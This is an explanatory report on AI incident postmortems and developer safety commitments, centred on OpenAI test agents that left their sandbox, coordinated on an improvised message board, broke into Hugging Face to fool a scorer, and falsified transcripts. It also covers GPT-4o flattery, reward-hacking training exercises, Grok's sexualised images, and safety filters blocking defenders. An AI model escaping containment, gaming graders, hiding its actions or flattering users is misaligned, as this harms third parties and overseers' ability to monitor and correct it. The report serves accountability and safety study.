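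Critics object that leaders can use blameless postmortems to escape responsibility. A postmortem that attributes a failure to "the process" may omit that an executive chose the process, cut the testing time or refused to pay for monitoring. This is a fair complaint about many postmortems, but a blameless postmortem can list an executive's decision as a cause, just as it would a badly placed control, and explain the reasons for it without condemning the person who made it.

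Aviation has other ways to hold people responsible. A regulator can take away a licence, and a court can award damages using evidence gathered separately. An AI developer's postmortem may be the only detailed account the public gets, so if it leaves out what leaders decided, outsiders may never find out.

### The over-flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI published an early public postmortem after an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made the model flatter its users. The model praised bad ideas, fuelled people's anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. It published a short explanation the next day and a longer one on May 2.

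In the longer account, OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. The company's tests looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway, a decision it described as "the wrong call".

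The account came out within a week and answers most of the six questions in a few pages. The admission about the expert testers is especially useful to other developers because it shows that the company trusted its measurements over experienced testers who disagreed. The account is weaker on the consequences. OpenAI acknowledged that flattery could endanger people's mental health, but did not report how many users it had harmed. OpenAI also promised several changes, such as treating problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, but set no deadlines.

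### The Hugging Face incident

A much more serious failure came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. It had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Without being told to, AI agents taking the test left their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on an experimental model that OpenAI used only for research, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

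The public can now follow the events from May onwards, largely thanks to the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | An OpenAI team saw signs of both in late May |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | OpenAI's responders |
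| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI opens an internal incident and finds that agents have taken over an internal service | OpenAI's security team, and the software's maker a day later |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects an intruder but cannot identify it |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publishes a first notice | The public |
| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate | OpenAI's responders |
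| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI admits responsibility | The public |
| August 5 | OpenAI gives a talk at Black Hat, a security conference | Those attending, and the public once the video is out |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes a 37-page report | The public |

On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later it got in touch again about some Hugging Face credentials that its investigation had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because its attacker had used them, and OpenAI realised that the attack had come from its own test. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) calls this moment his favourite detail of the Black Hat talk.

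OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found out and told the public the next day. The serious delays came earlier, when OpenAI had signs of trouble but did not understand them.

### First notices and their corrections

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is a good example of a first notice. It lists what the intruder had reached and the fixes the company had made. The company apologised for the disruption and advised users to replace their access tokens. It had reported the attack to the police, and admitted it did not know which AI model was behind the attack or whether the intruder had reached any customer data.

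OpenAI's notice of July 21, which explained how its models broke into another business, was less restrained. OpenAI (2026) took responsibility and offered preliminary findings "to help defenders understand what happened", but it also encouraged defenders to apply for access to its models, an invitation that might have been better made later.

OpenAI also had to correct the notice, which had described the more capable of the two models as "pre-release", suggesting that customers would soon get it. On July 28 the company explained that the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) noted that this made the incident wider than people had thought, and that OpenAI had not named the services.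 Reuters had reported that one of those affected was a customer of Modal, which rents out computing power.

Corrections like these are normal because a first notice has to appear before the investigation is finished. OpenAI dated them and put them at the top of the original page, where readers could see what had changed. Waiting for certainty would have left Hugging Face's users wondering who had attacked them.

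Other companies wanted the full explanation sooner. At a round table on July 23, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident. The next day the company promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune (2026). The report came out five weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility.

### Timeline and missed warnings

OpenAI's report is strongest on chronology. It ends with a table of events from April 20 to July 20, most of them timed to the minute, which is detailed enough for readers to check the company's description of its response. In the main text, OpenAI writes that it stopped the tests "shortly after investigating the initial alert" of July 19. According to the table, the alert came at 12:03 and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets belonging to OpenAI. Responders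 may have needed that time to understand what they were seeing, but OpenAI does not explain the gap.

The report is also frank about most of the warnings that OpenAI missed. The June 27 alert is the most troubling. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test and learned that agents were using an internal service as an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. When OpenAI opened its internal incident eight days later, the leaders responsible for the response did not know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered. The report does not explain why the responders' findings had not reached them.

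OpenAI handled the July 5 incident much like an ordinary software vulnerability. It took the affected service offline, blocked the weakness, reported it to JFrog, which makes the software, and restarted the tests on July 7. Coordinated disclosure should work this way for a bug in someone else's software, but the response did not address why the agents had looked for a way out. By early on July 8, they had reached the internet again.

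OpenAI admits more fault in its summary of the incident than in its technical report. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says "should have" instead, which concedes that the company fell short of what it ought to have done. The wording may matter in court, since California has sued OpenAI over the incident.

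### Causes and decisions

OpenAI explains its models' behaviour in detail. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked. During training, OpenAI had sometimes unintentionally rewarded models for cheating and for improvising ways to communicate, which made both behaviours more likely.

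OpenAI explains less about its own conduct. The company already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the test is fairly easy to pass. OpenAI had used what it learned from this incident to make the monitors in its investigation better at spotting such behaviour, and the current system may have benefited too.

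OpenAI only partly answers the more important question of why the monitors were not running. It says it had concentrated on agents that its staff use for coding, but does not explain who decided that a hacking test with reduced safeguards could run without the monitors, or whether anyone considered the question.

The report is weakest on leaders' decisions. It does not identify who approved restarting the tests on July 7 or what that person knew about the agents' behaviour. OpenAI was right not to name the employee who gave the advice on June 27. A blameless postmortem should protect that person, but it should also explain what rules they were following, how much they had been told, and whether anyone on call had the authority to stop a test. OpenAI promises to clarify who can pause a test, which suggests that this was unclear at the time. It is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents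 and has left that part of the explanation for later.

AI developers also have a way of avoiding blame that airlines do not. Much of the report describes what the agents did wrong, so readers could easily blame them rather than OpenAI, which trained them, gave them tasks that may have been impossible, and let them work for a very long time without adequate monitoring. Explaining the agents' behaviour, like explaining the bomber pilots' mistakes, requires asking what allowed it.

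### Effects and remedies

The report gives a fairly full account of the harm to others. Agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private collections of source code and obtained a limited amount of internal data. One agent copied part of a private dataset into a public one. Another took over a customer's application on Modal, though Modal confirmed its own platform was not compromised. OpenAI calls another affected company only "Organization 1", so that company's customers cannot tell from the report that an intruder used an account there.

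After the attack, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, according to an article by Rob T. Lee for the security training institute SANS. The agents had left pieces of test code all over its systems, and responders could not tell this code from real malicious software.

OpenAI's report gives dates for its emergency measures but no deadlines for its longer-term plan. OpenAI blocked the hacking test on July 20 and had shut down nearly all work with the experimental family of models by July 23, though it found and stopped one more version on July 29. The report lists many measures under the heading "Changes made", but the text below that heading shows that OpenAI is still developing several of them, so an outsider can't tell which changes are finished.

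### What Fortune found missing

Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the report lacked the instructions OpenAI had given the agents, the messages the company had shown at Black Hat, and any computer code.

The agents' instructions matter most, because if OpenAI had told them to succeed by any means, the break-in would look more like obedience than misbehaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside review published the same day, gives the gist of those instructions. They made it clear that the agents should attack the practice target only through one specified weakness, and warned that other approaches would fail. The agents discussed this rule at length and worked hard to get around it. This largely rules out the possibility that they were just following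 instructions, though publishing the exact wording would let other researchers check.

The technical report quotes only one message, a request for a file. This is a smaller problem because OpenAI's summary quotes many more, along with some of the agents' reasoning. One agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and considered going ahead anyway, while others refused to take part. Someone who reads only the technical report will miss some of the most revealing evidence.

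The lack of attack code is the easiest omission to defend. Other AI developers need to know what kinds of weakness to look for in their own test environments, and the report describes those in detail. Working code would add little for them and could help criminals.

### Hugging Face's account

Hugging Face published a 23-page postmortem, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27, two weeks after the attack ended and a month before OpenAI published its postmortem. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's postmortem but published only a seven-point update of its own at the time. Hugging Face had recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions from its logs. Forlini found Hugging Face's account noticeably more technical than OpenAI's, with specific lines of code and evidence from its systems.

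It was also more precise about what the agents had taken from customers, which anyone who kept private data on the site would have wanted to know. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents reached was solutions to the hacking test, stored in five datasets.

The incident was easier for Hugging Face to discuss publicly, since it was the victim and had caught the intruder itself. Even so, there were signs of weaknesses on its side. The agents spread through its systems over a weekend, and the company later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Lee adds that the agents' early probing set off only weak signals, none strong enough on its own for anyone to follow up.

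Hugging Face, which had more reason than OpenAI to raise the issue, also complained that safeguards on leading commercial AI models blocked its responders' requests for help analysing the attack, because the requests contained real attack commands. The company had to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers instead. Lee, who co-wrote a separate postmortem for heads of corporate security, considers the blocking more important than the break-in itself. Legitimate users of Fable 5 had the same problem, but Hugging Face faced it during an emergency. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted defenders.

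Hugging Face could only infer why the agents had attacked it. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's conclusion that, "as far as we were able to infer", the agent was trying to cheat on its test. Hugging Face believed that the agents were trying to steal the solutions. OpenAI had said much the same on July 21.

### The review by METR and Redwood Research

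The outside review showed that this explanation was incomplete. OpenAI asked two non-profits to examine the agents' behaviour: METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Two people from METR and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices.

They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents had worked out how to produce correct answers within hours of finding one another. But they had read a paper describing the test and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they got their answers and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

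The agents' motive matters for preventing another attack. If they had only wanted the answers, OpenAI could reduce the danger by keeping answers away from them. But OpenAI has to use training to deal with agents that will break into another company to disguise their cheating. OpenAI's summary largely matches METR's account of the motive, though its technical report still describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions.

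METR and OpenAI also seem to disagree about whether the agents falsified records. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained false entries that agents had created to test ways of hiding what they did. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two may be describing different records, but neither report settles the question. Anyone who investigates AI agents will now have to ask whether the agents altered the records.

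### What independence required and lacked

METR published the terms of the review, so readers can judge for themselves how independent it was:

| What independence requires | What the reviewers had |
|---|---|
| Choosing the questions and the period | Seven agreed questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request, and dates set by OpenAI |
| Access to evidence | About 1,300 transcripts supplied by OpenAI and conversations with nine of its researchers, but no direct access to its systems or to the main model |
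| Enough time | Six days at OpenAI's offices, after an initial plan for two |
| Freedom from financial ties | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |
| Control over publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |
| Reliable tools | Analysis mostly by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack |

Some of these limits did less harm than one might expect. To check whether OpenAI had left out important transcripts, the reviewers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had sent them. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. The web version of Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states at the top, along with the dates, that OpenAI removed nothing important to the reviewers' conclusions except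 where the report notes it.

Using GPT-5.6 Sol was riskier. The reviewers had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents that sometimes made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. The reviewers did not catch the model lying, but admit they might have missed it if it had lied.

The most damaging restriction was the period the review covered. It formally ran from June 26 to July 13, but the reviewers saw only one transcript from before July 7, so they studied the attack on Hugging Face closely but learned little about the weeks when OpenAI might have prevented it. The review also excluded the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Ajeya Cotra, one of the reviewers, writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the review began a week before the Black Hat talk. OpenAI revealed in that talk that the trouble had started in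 May, but the review period did not change.

The review's questions were also narrow. The reviewers could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation or its planned remedies. They did not ask how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether similar incidents had occurred. According to The Decoder, METR had itself argued that a full investigation, which could take weeks or months, should cover root causes and whether the developer's remedies would address them. METR also saw a place for quick, narrow reviews that establish basic facts, and this one did so within a month.

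OpenAI deserves credit for letting outside reviewers from METR read over a thousand unedited transcripts and for inviting them back twice when they found gaps. But METR depended on those invitations, and its staff acknowledge in a footnote that worry about discouraging future ones from companies affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. The NTSB doesn't face this problem because an airline cannot refuse an investigation or edit the findings.

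An investigator with similar powers could have required OpenAI to explain why its staff let the test continue on June 27. That date fell within METR's formal period, but none of the seven questions covered OpenAI's response to its own alerts.

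## Remedies and commitments to safer models

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI blocked the hacking test, restricted access to the experimental model, began changing how it trains later models and postponed its largest training run. A company can block a test in a day, but changing how it trains models takes months, and for most of that time outsiders must rely on the company's own statements that the work is under way.

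### What a developer can do

Developers have six main remedies, listed here roughly from mildest to strongest:

| Remedy | What it fixes | Main cost | Once an open-weight model is out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one technique | A known route to harmful help | Classifiers refuse more harmless requests | Works only on services that add the filter |
| Retrain the model | The model's own tendencies | Weeks or months of work, with uncertain results | Old copies stay the same |
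| Restrict access | Use by people the developer has not vetted | Honest users lose access too | Impossible |
| Roll back | A fault that a recent change introduced | Users lose the improvements as well | Impossible for existing copies |
| Withdraw the model | All use through the developer | Customers lose a product they rely on | Impossible |
| Delay the next model | Gives time to prepare for new abilities | The developer may fall behind its rivals | Possible, but does nothing about the current model |

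Blocking a technique doesn't change what a model is able to do, but simple protections can still greatly reduce how often it misbehaves. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often its models would break into outside systems during the hacking test. The rate fell more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the standing instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. OpenAI already had these protections but had not used them in the test.

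Retraining is a more fundamental remedy. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other companies' systems. Anthropic's public models behaved much better in the same simulations. Removing flawed exercises is slow, however. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training exercises for about a month and found problems in over 10% of them. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed exercises in use longer.

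A rollback works best when the developer notices the fault early. OpenAI began withdrawing its overly flattering GPT-4o update three days after it finished releasing it. Developers can also roll back a model that is still in training. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had started writing notes to a reviewer nobody had mentioned and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. With the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company did not detect a tendency to cheat until late in training, when rolling back would have been far more expensive.

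Withdrawing a model is most disruptive when people already depend on it, as Fable 5's users did in June. Stopping a launch partway through disappoints fewer people. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

### Four questions for any promise

A remedy that a company has announced but not finished is a promise. To count as a *commitment* that others can hold the company to, it should answer four questions:

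1. What exactly will the company do?
2. By what date?
3. Who will check?
4. What happens if the company breaks the promise?

A specific commitment states what will be done, who will do it, by when, and what happens if the deadline is missed. A company that says only "We take security very seriously" gives none of these details. It would give all four if it said that an outside auditor would publish a report on its test environments by March 31, and that it would run no hacking tests after that date until the report was out.

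The main promises of 2026 fall somewhere in between:

| | Anthropic to the US government, June | OpenAI after Hugging Face, August | Anthropic's training delay, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Early access to models, prompt warnings about jailbreaks, joint research, work on a common standard | More secure test environments, wider monitoring, better training, clearer rules for incidents | Start training the next model later and improve security first |
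| Date | None | None for most unfinished work | January at the earliest |
| Checked by | Government agencies | An internal group and a board committee | Anthropic, and perhaps evaluators working inside it |
| Consequence | None stated | None stated | None stated |

### Anthropic's promises to the US government

Anthropic published its promises on June 30, the day the government lifted the export controls on Fable 5. The company said it would give officials early access to any model that "materially" advanced abilities relevant to national security, and to the model's safeguards, so they could test both before a broad release. It would quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the government and let officials test the new safeguards. It would also share its threat intelligence reports with the government before publishing them.

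Anthropic's promises to give officials models before launch and tell them about jailbreaks are fairly specific, but it did not say how many days before a launch officials would get a model, or how soon they would hear about a jailbreak. It also appears to decide for itself which models and jailbreaks are important enough to share. Its other promises are vaguer. It offered a "significant" amount of computing power for government research without giving a figure, and said it would work with the government and other companies towards a voluntary security standard.

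Officials can tell whether they received a model in time to test it. The public can't, unless one side publishes the dates.

Anthropic named no penalty for breaking its commitments, but the government had just shown that it could cut off the company's newest products in an evening, and it also controlled their return. Fortune (2026) quotes the letter in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again because Anthropic had made progress on the risks. This power gives Anthropic a strong reason to keep its commitments. But officials decide when to use it, and in June they had used it without giving Anthropic the technical details. They could overlook a broken commitment or impose new restrictions on a company that had kept them all.

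### OpenAI's plan of action

OpenAI's most precise promise is about how it responds to alerts from its monitors. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the most serious alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause whatever caused it.

On July 19, the tests kept running for more than five hours after an alert. If this rule had covered that alert and the system had paged someone at once, the tests should have stopped after about half an hour, some two hours before agents read OpenAI's passwords and keys. People can still ignore the rule, though. OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responded, but has not said when it will be ready.

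OpenAI also now requires monitors to read the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in a test or in *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. This requirement would have covered the hacking test, which went unmonitored.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which consists of the company's own safety leaders, has reviewed the investigation and the planned changes. So has the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the foundation that oversees the company. OpenAI calls the committee's oversight independent, but it has not asked anyone outside its organisation to confirm that it has completed the plan.

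OpenAI has already paused some of its training and research. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and many research projects would stay paused until they met a tougher security standard. The pauses were partly a response to the hacking ability of its forthcoming Astra model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that such pauses were a good first step, but that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry.

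### Anthropic's training delay

On November 30, Amodei (2026) set out a plan for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and listed what Anthropic, which he runs, was already doing voluntarily. Anthropic had postponed *pretraining*, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted to meet a higher standard of security and *alignment* (getting a model to behave as people intend) before starting.

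Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety projects and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. The company had also set up restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

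Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. This is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has also paused general release of new advanced models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

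The delay has a start date and an earliest end date, so its timing is clearer than that of the other promises. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. But Anthropic has not said what would satisfy it, so outsiders will not be able to tell whether the models have become safer or the six weeks have just run out.

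It is also hard to verify that there was a delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Tech Trenches also provides one good piece of evidence against a bluff. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on October 26, and a false statement there could have legal consequences.

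Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. Index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

### Two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used a computer model to estimate how much the six-week training delay would slow dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Its staff can keep testing ideas and improving methods with existing models, and use the results when pretraining starts.

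The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic applied it to every new model. Lifland's median estimates are that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model from Lifland's group to estimate that superintelligence would arrive 37 days later with Anthropic's wait and 126 days later with a 60-day wait, the shortest that Amodei wants the law to require. The effect is limited because researchers can use the previous model, which is only slightly worse, while they wait.

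All these figures depend on one model of how AI progress will speed up, which nobody can test in advance. They also measure when dangerous abilities arrive, but a developer can reduce the danger without changing that date. A thief who copies a model's parameters can run it without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot get the copy back. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make theft much harder, the delay could be worthwhile even if it postpones the next model by only three days.

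Another reason Lifland welcomes the 14-day wait is that it gives a company practice at withholding a new model from its own researchers, which may be hard to do for the first time in an emergency. But he considers both measures far too small, and would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while seeking an international agreement. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher. He had compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and thinks Anthropic has offered to slow down to 85.

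### Grok and the images of real people

A company can also announce an immediate restriction that turns out not to work. From late December 2025, people on the social network X asked the chatbot Grok to alter photographs of women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or less. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

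xAI, the developer of Grok and owner of X, announced two main restrictions in January 2026:

| Date | Restriction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January 9 | Only paying subscribers could get images by replying to Grok on X | Journalists found that others could still make them with X's editing button or in Grok's separate app |
| January 14 | Grok's account on X would stop editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing, for all users | The public flood on X subsided, but Grok still produced such images when people used the chatbot directly |

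Charging for the feature was a weak remedy because an image made by a subscriber does the same harm to the person in it. The second restriction addressed that harm but left open other ways of using the same model.

Reuters tested Grok after the second announcement. Nine reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions, often telling Grok that the person had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) later that month. The drop might reflect a partial fix or just a different set of requests. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or very similar requests, so preventing this was possible.

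xAI appointed nobody to check the restrictions, which left the job to reporters. The consequences came from governments. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation into X. A developer announcing a restriction like this could publish the same test from before and after, run on every product that uses the model. That would have exposed the problem within a day.

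### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine others joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) examined whether the companies had followed through. It split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators using the original wording, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models or limited which staff could reach a model's parameters. A company scored a point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met by the end of 2024.

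OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The paper gives an average of 54%, but the abstract Wang and colleagues posted on the conference's website gives 52%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

The companies did worst on protecting their models' parameters from theft, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. Three years after making the commitment, Anthropic gave this kind of security as a main reason for delaying its next model.

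A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, but the company may still have acted. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Some signatories largely don't develop their own models, and Apple had signed only in July 2024. Yes-or-no scoring can also overstate what a company has done. A company could presumably earn a point for a bug bounty that covers its AI systems even if the bounty excluded jailbreaks.

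The study is therefore a better measure of whether companies can show that they kept their promises than of whether they kept them. The White House had asked for the promises without creating a way to follow up on them. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments, suited to what each company does, with a public report after, say, six months.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before another summit in Paris the following February. Each framework was to explain which risks the company would consider intolerable. The companies also agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Four more companies signed later.

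By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR's list of published frameworks included 12 of the 20 companies. xAI published only a draft in time for the Paris summit. It promised a final version within three months, missed that deadline too, and published it in August 2025.

A fixed date made these failures easy to see, and anyone could check whether a document existed. Checking whether a company follows its framework is much harder, because it requires knowing what the company's tests found and what its leaders decided. The commitments also let each company write its own thresholds and revise them later.

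### Promises that companies rewrote

Two leading developers have since made their frameworks more flexible, and both cited competition. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge that it was adjusting its requirements, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

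Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its 2023 commitment not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Under the new policy, it would consider a delay if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping while its competitors kept going.

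Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* reports a reply from Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation. He argued that AI companies had spent years delaying laws that would have bound their rivals, and so had helped create the race they now used as an excuse. This criticism is fair to the industry as a whole, but less fair to Anthropic, which has supported some regulation.

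Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic delayed a model anyway. A company that does more than its policy requires is better than one that breaks a strict policy, but the weaker policy gives everyone else less to rely on. Anthropic could end the current delay in January without breaking any promise.

Developers should still be able to change a policy that turns out to be mistaken, since they wrote most of these policies before seeing the models involved. A company could make such changes more credible by announcing them well before the model that would benefit from them and publishing the old and new wording side by side.

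### When rivals have promised nothing

Kaplan's argument resembles a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if they cooperated. Suppose two developers would each like six months to make their models safer. If only one pauses, the other takes its customers and builds the dangerous model anyway, but if neither pauses, both face the danger unprepared. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position this way in July, after staff from several of them signed a petition for a coordinated slowdown. Leo Gao, a signatory who works at OpenAI, compared an uncontrolled acceleration in AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

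The argument applies to only some of the remedies. If OpenAI had monitored its hacking test properly, Hugging Face would have been safe from OpenAI's agents whatever Google or Anthropic did. Warning victims and stopping a chatbot from undressing people in photographs also work regardless of what rivals do. These promises protect particular people from one company's product, so a rival's carelessness doesn't justify breaking them.

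A delay is different because its value depends partly on what other developers do in the meantime. Even here, developers may lose less by acting first than they claim. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back new models for longer, Chinese companies would have less to copy. This supports a slowdown by all the leading American companies, but does little to support one company slowing down alone, since its American rivals are rarely more than a few months ahead or behind.

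Amodei believes a company can also lead its rivals to improve their safety practices. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few people have done this. He has an obvious interest in believing so. The method is plausible for practices that are easy to adopt, such as publishing a safety framework, but it is less likely to persuade a competitor to give up months of progress.

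A developer could promise to pause only if others do the same. Tech Trenches objects that the developer would never have to keep such a pledge, because at least one rival would always refuse. That is a danger if the condition is vague, so a more useful pledge would name the rivals, the length of the pause and the people who would verify it. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic has called for a global arrangement to slow or pause development, with a credible way for companies to show that they had slowed down. Anthropic gave few specifics, and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine he did not think the call was genuine.

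Several leading companies have since signed an agreement with President Trump to police their own models. Amodei wants laws that go further, because one company that ignores the rules could endanger everyone. He would require every frontier company to host evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, and let the government block the release and internal use of any model that posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic already works with such evaluators voluntarily. If Anthropic let them publish their findings, they could tell the public in January whether the company had met its new security standard before it started training.

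## What the law requires developers to report

Amodei wants stricter laws, but California, New York, Illinois, the European Union and China already require developers to report some failures to the authorities. The US federal arrangement under the June 2026 executive order is voluntary. Outside China, the reporting laws mostly apply only after serious harm, so they cover few of the discoveries developers made in 2025 and 2026.

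### Three similar state laws

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use nearly the same definitions and take effect on January 1, 2027. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

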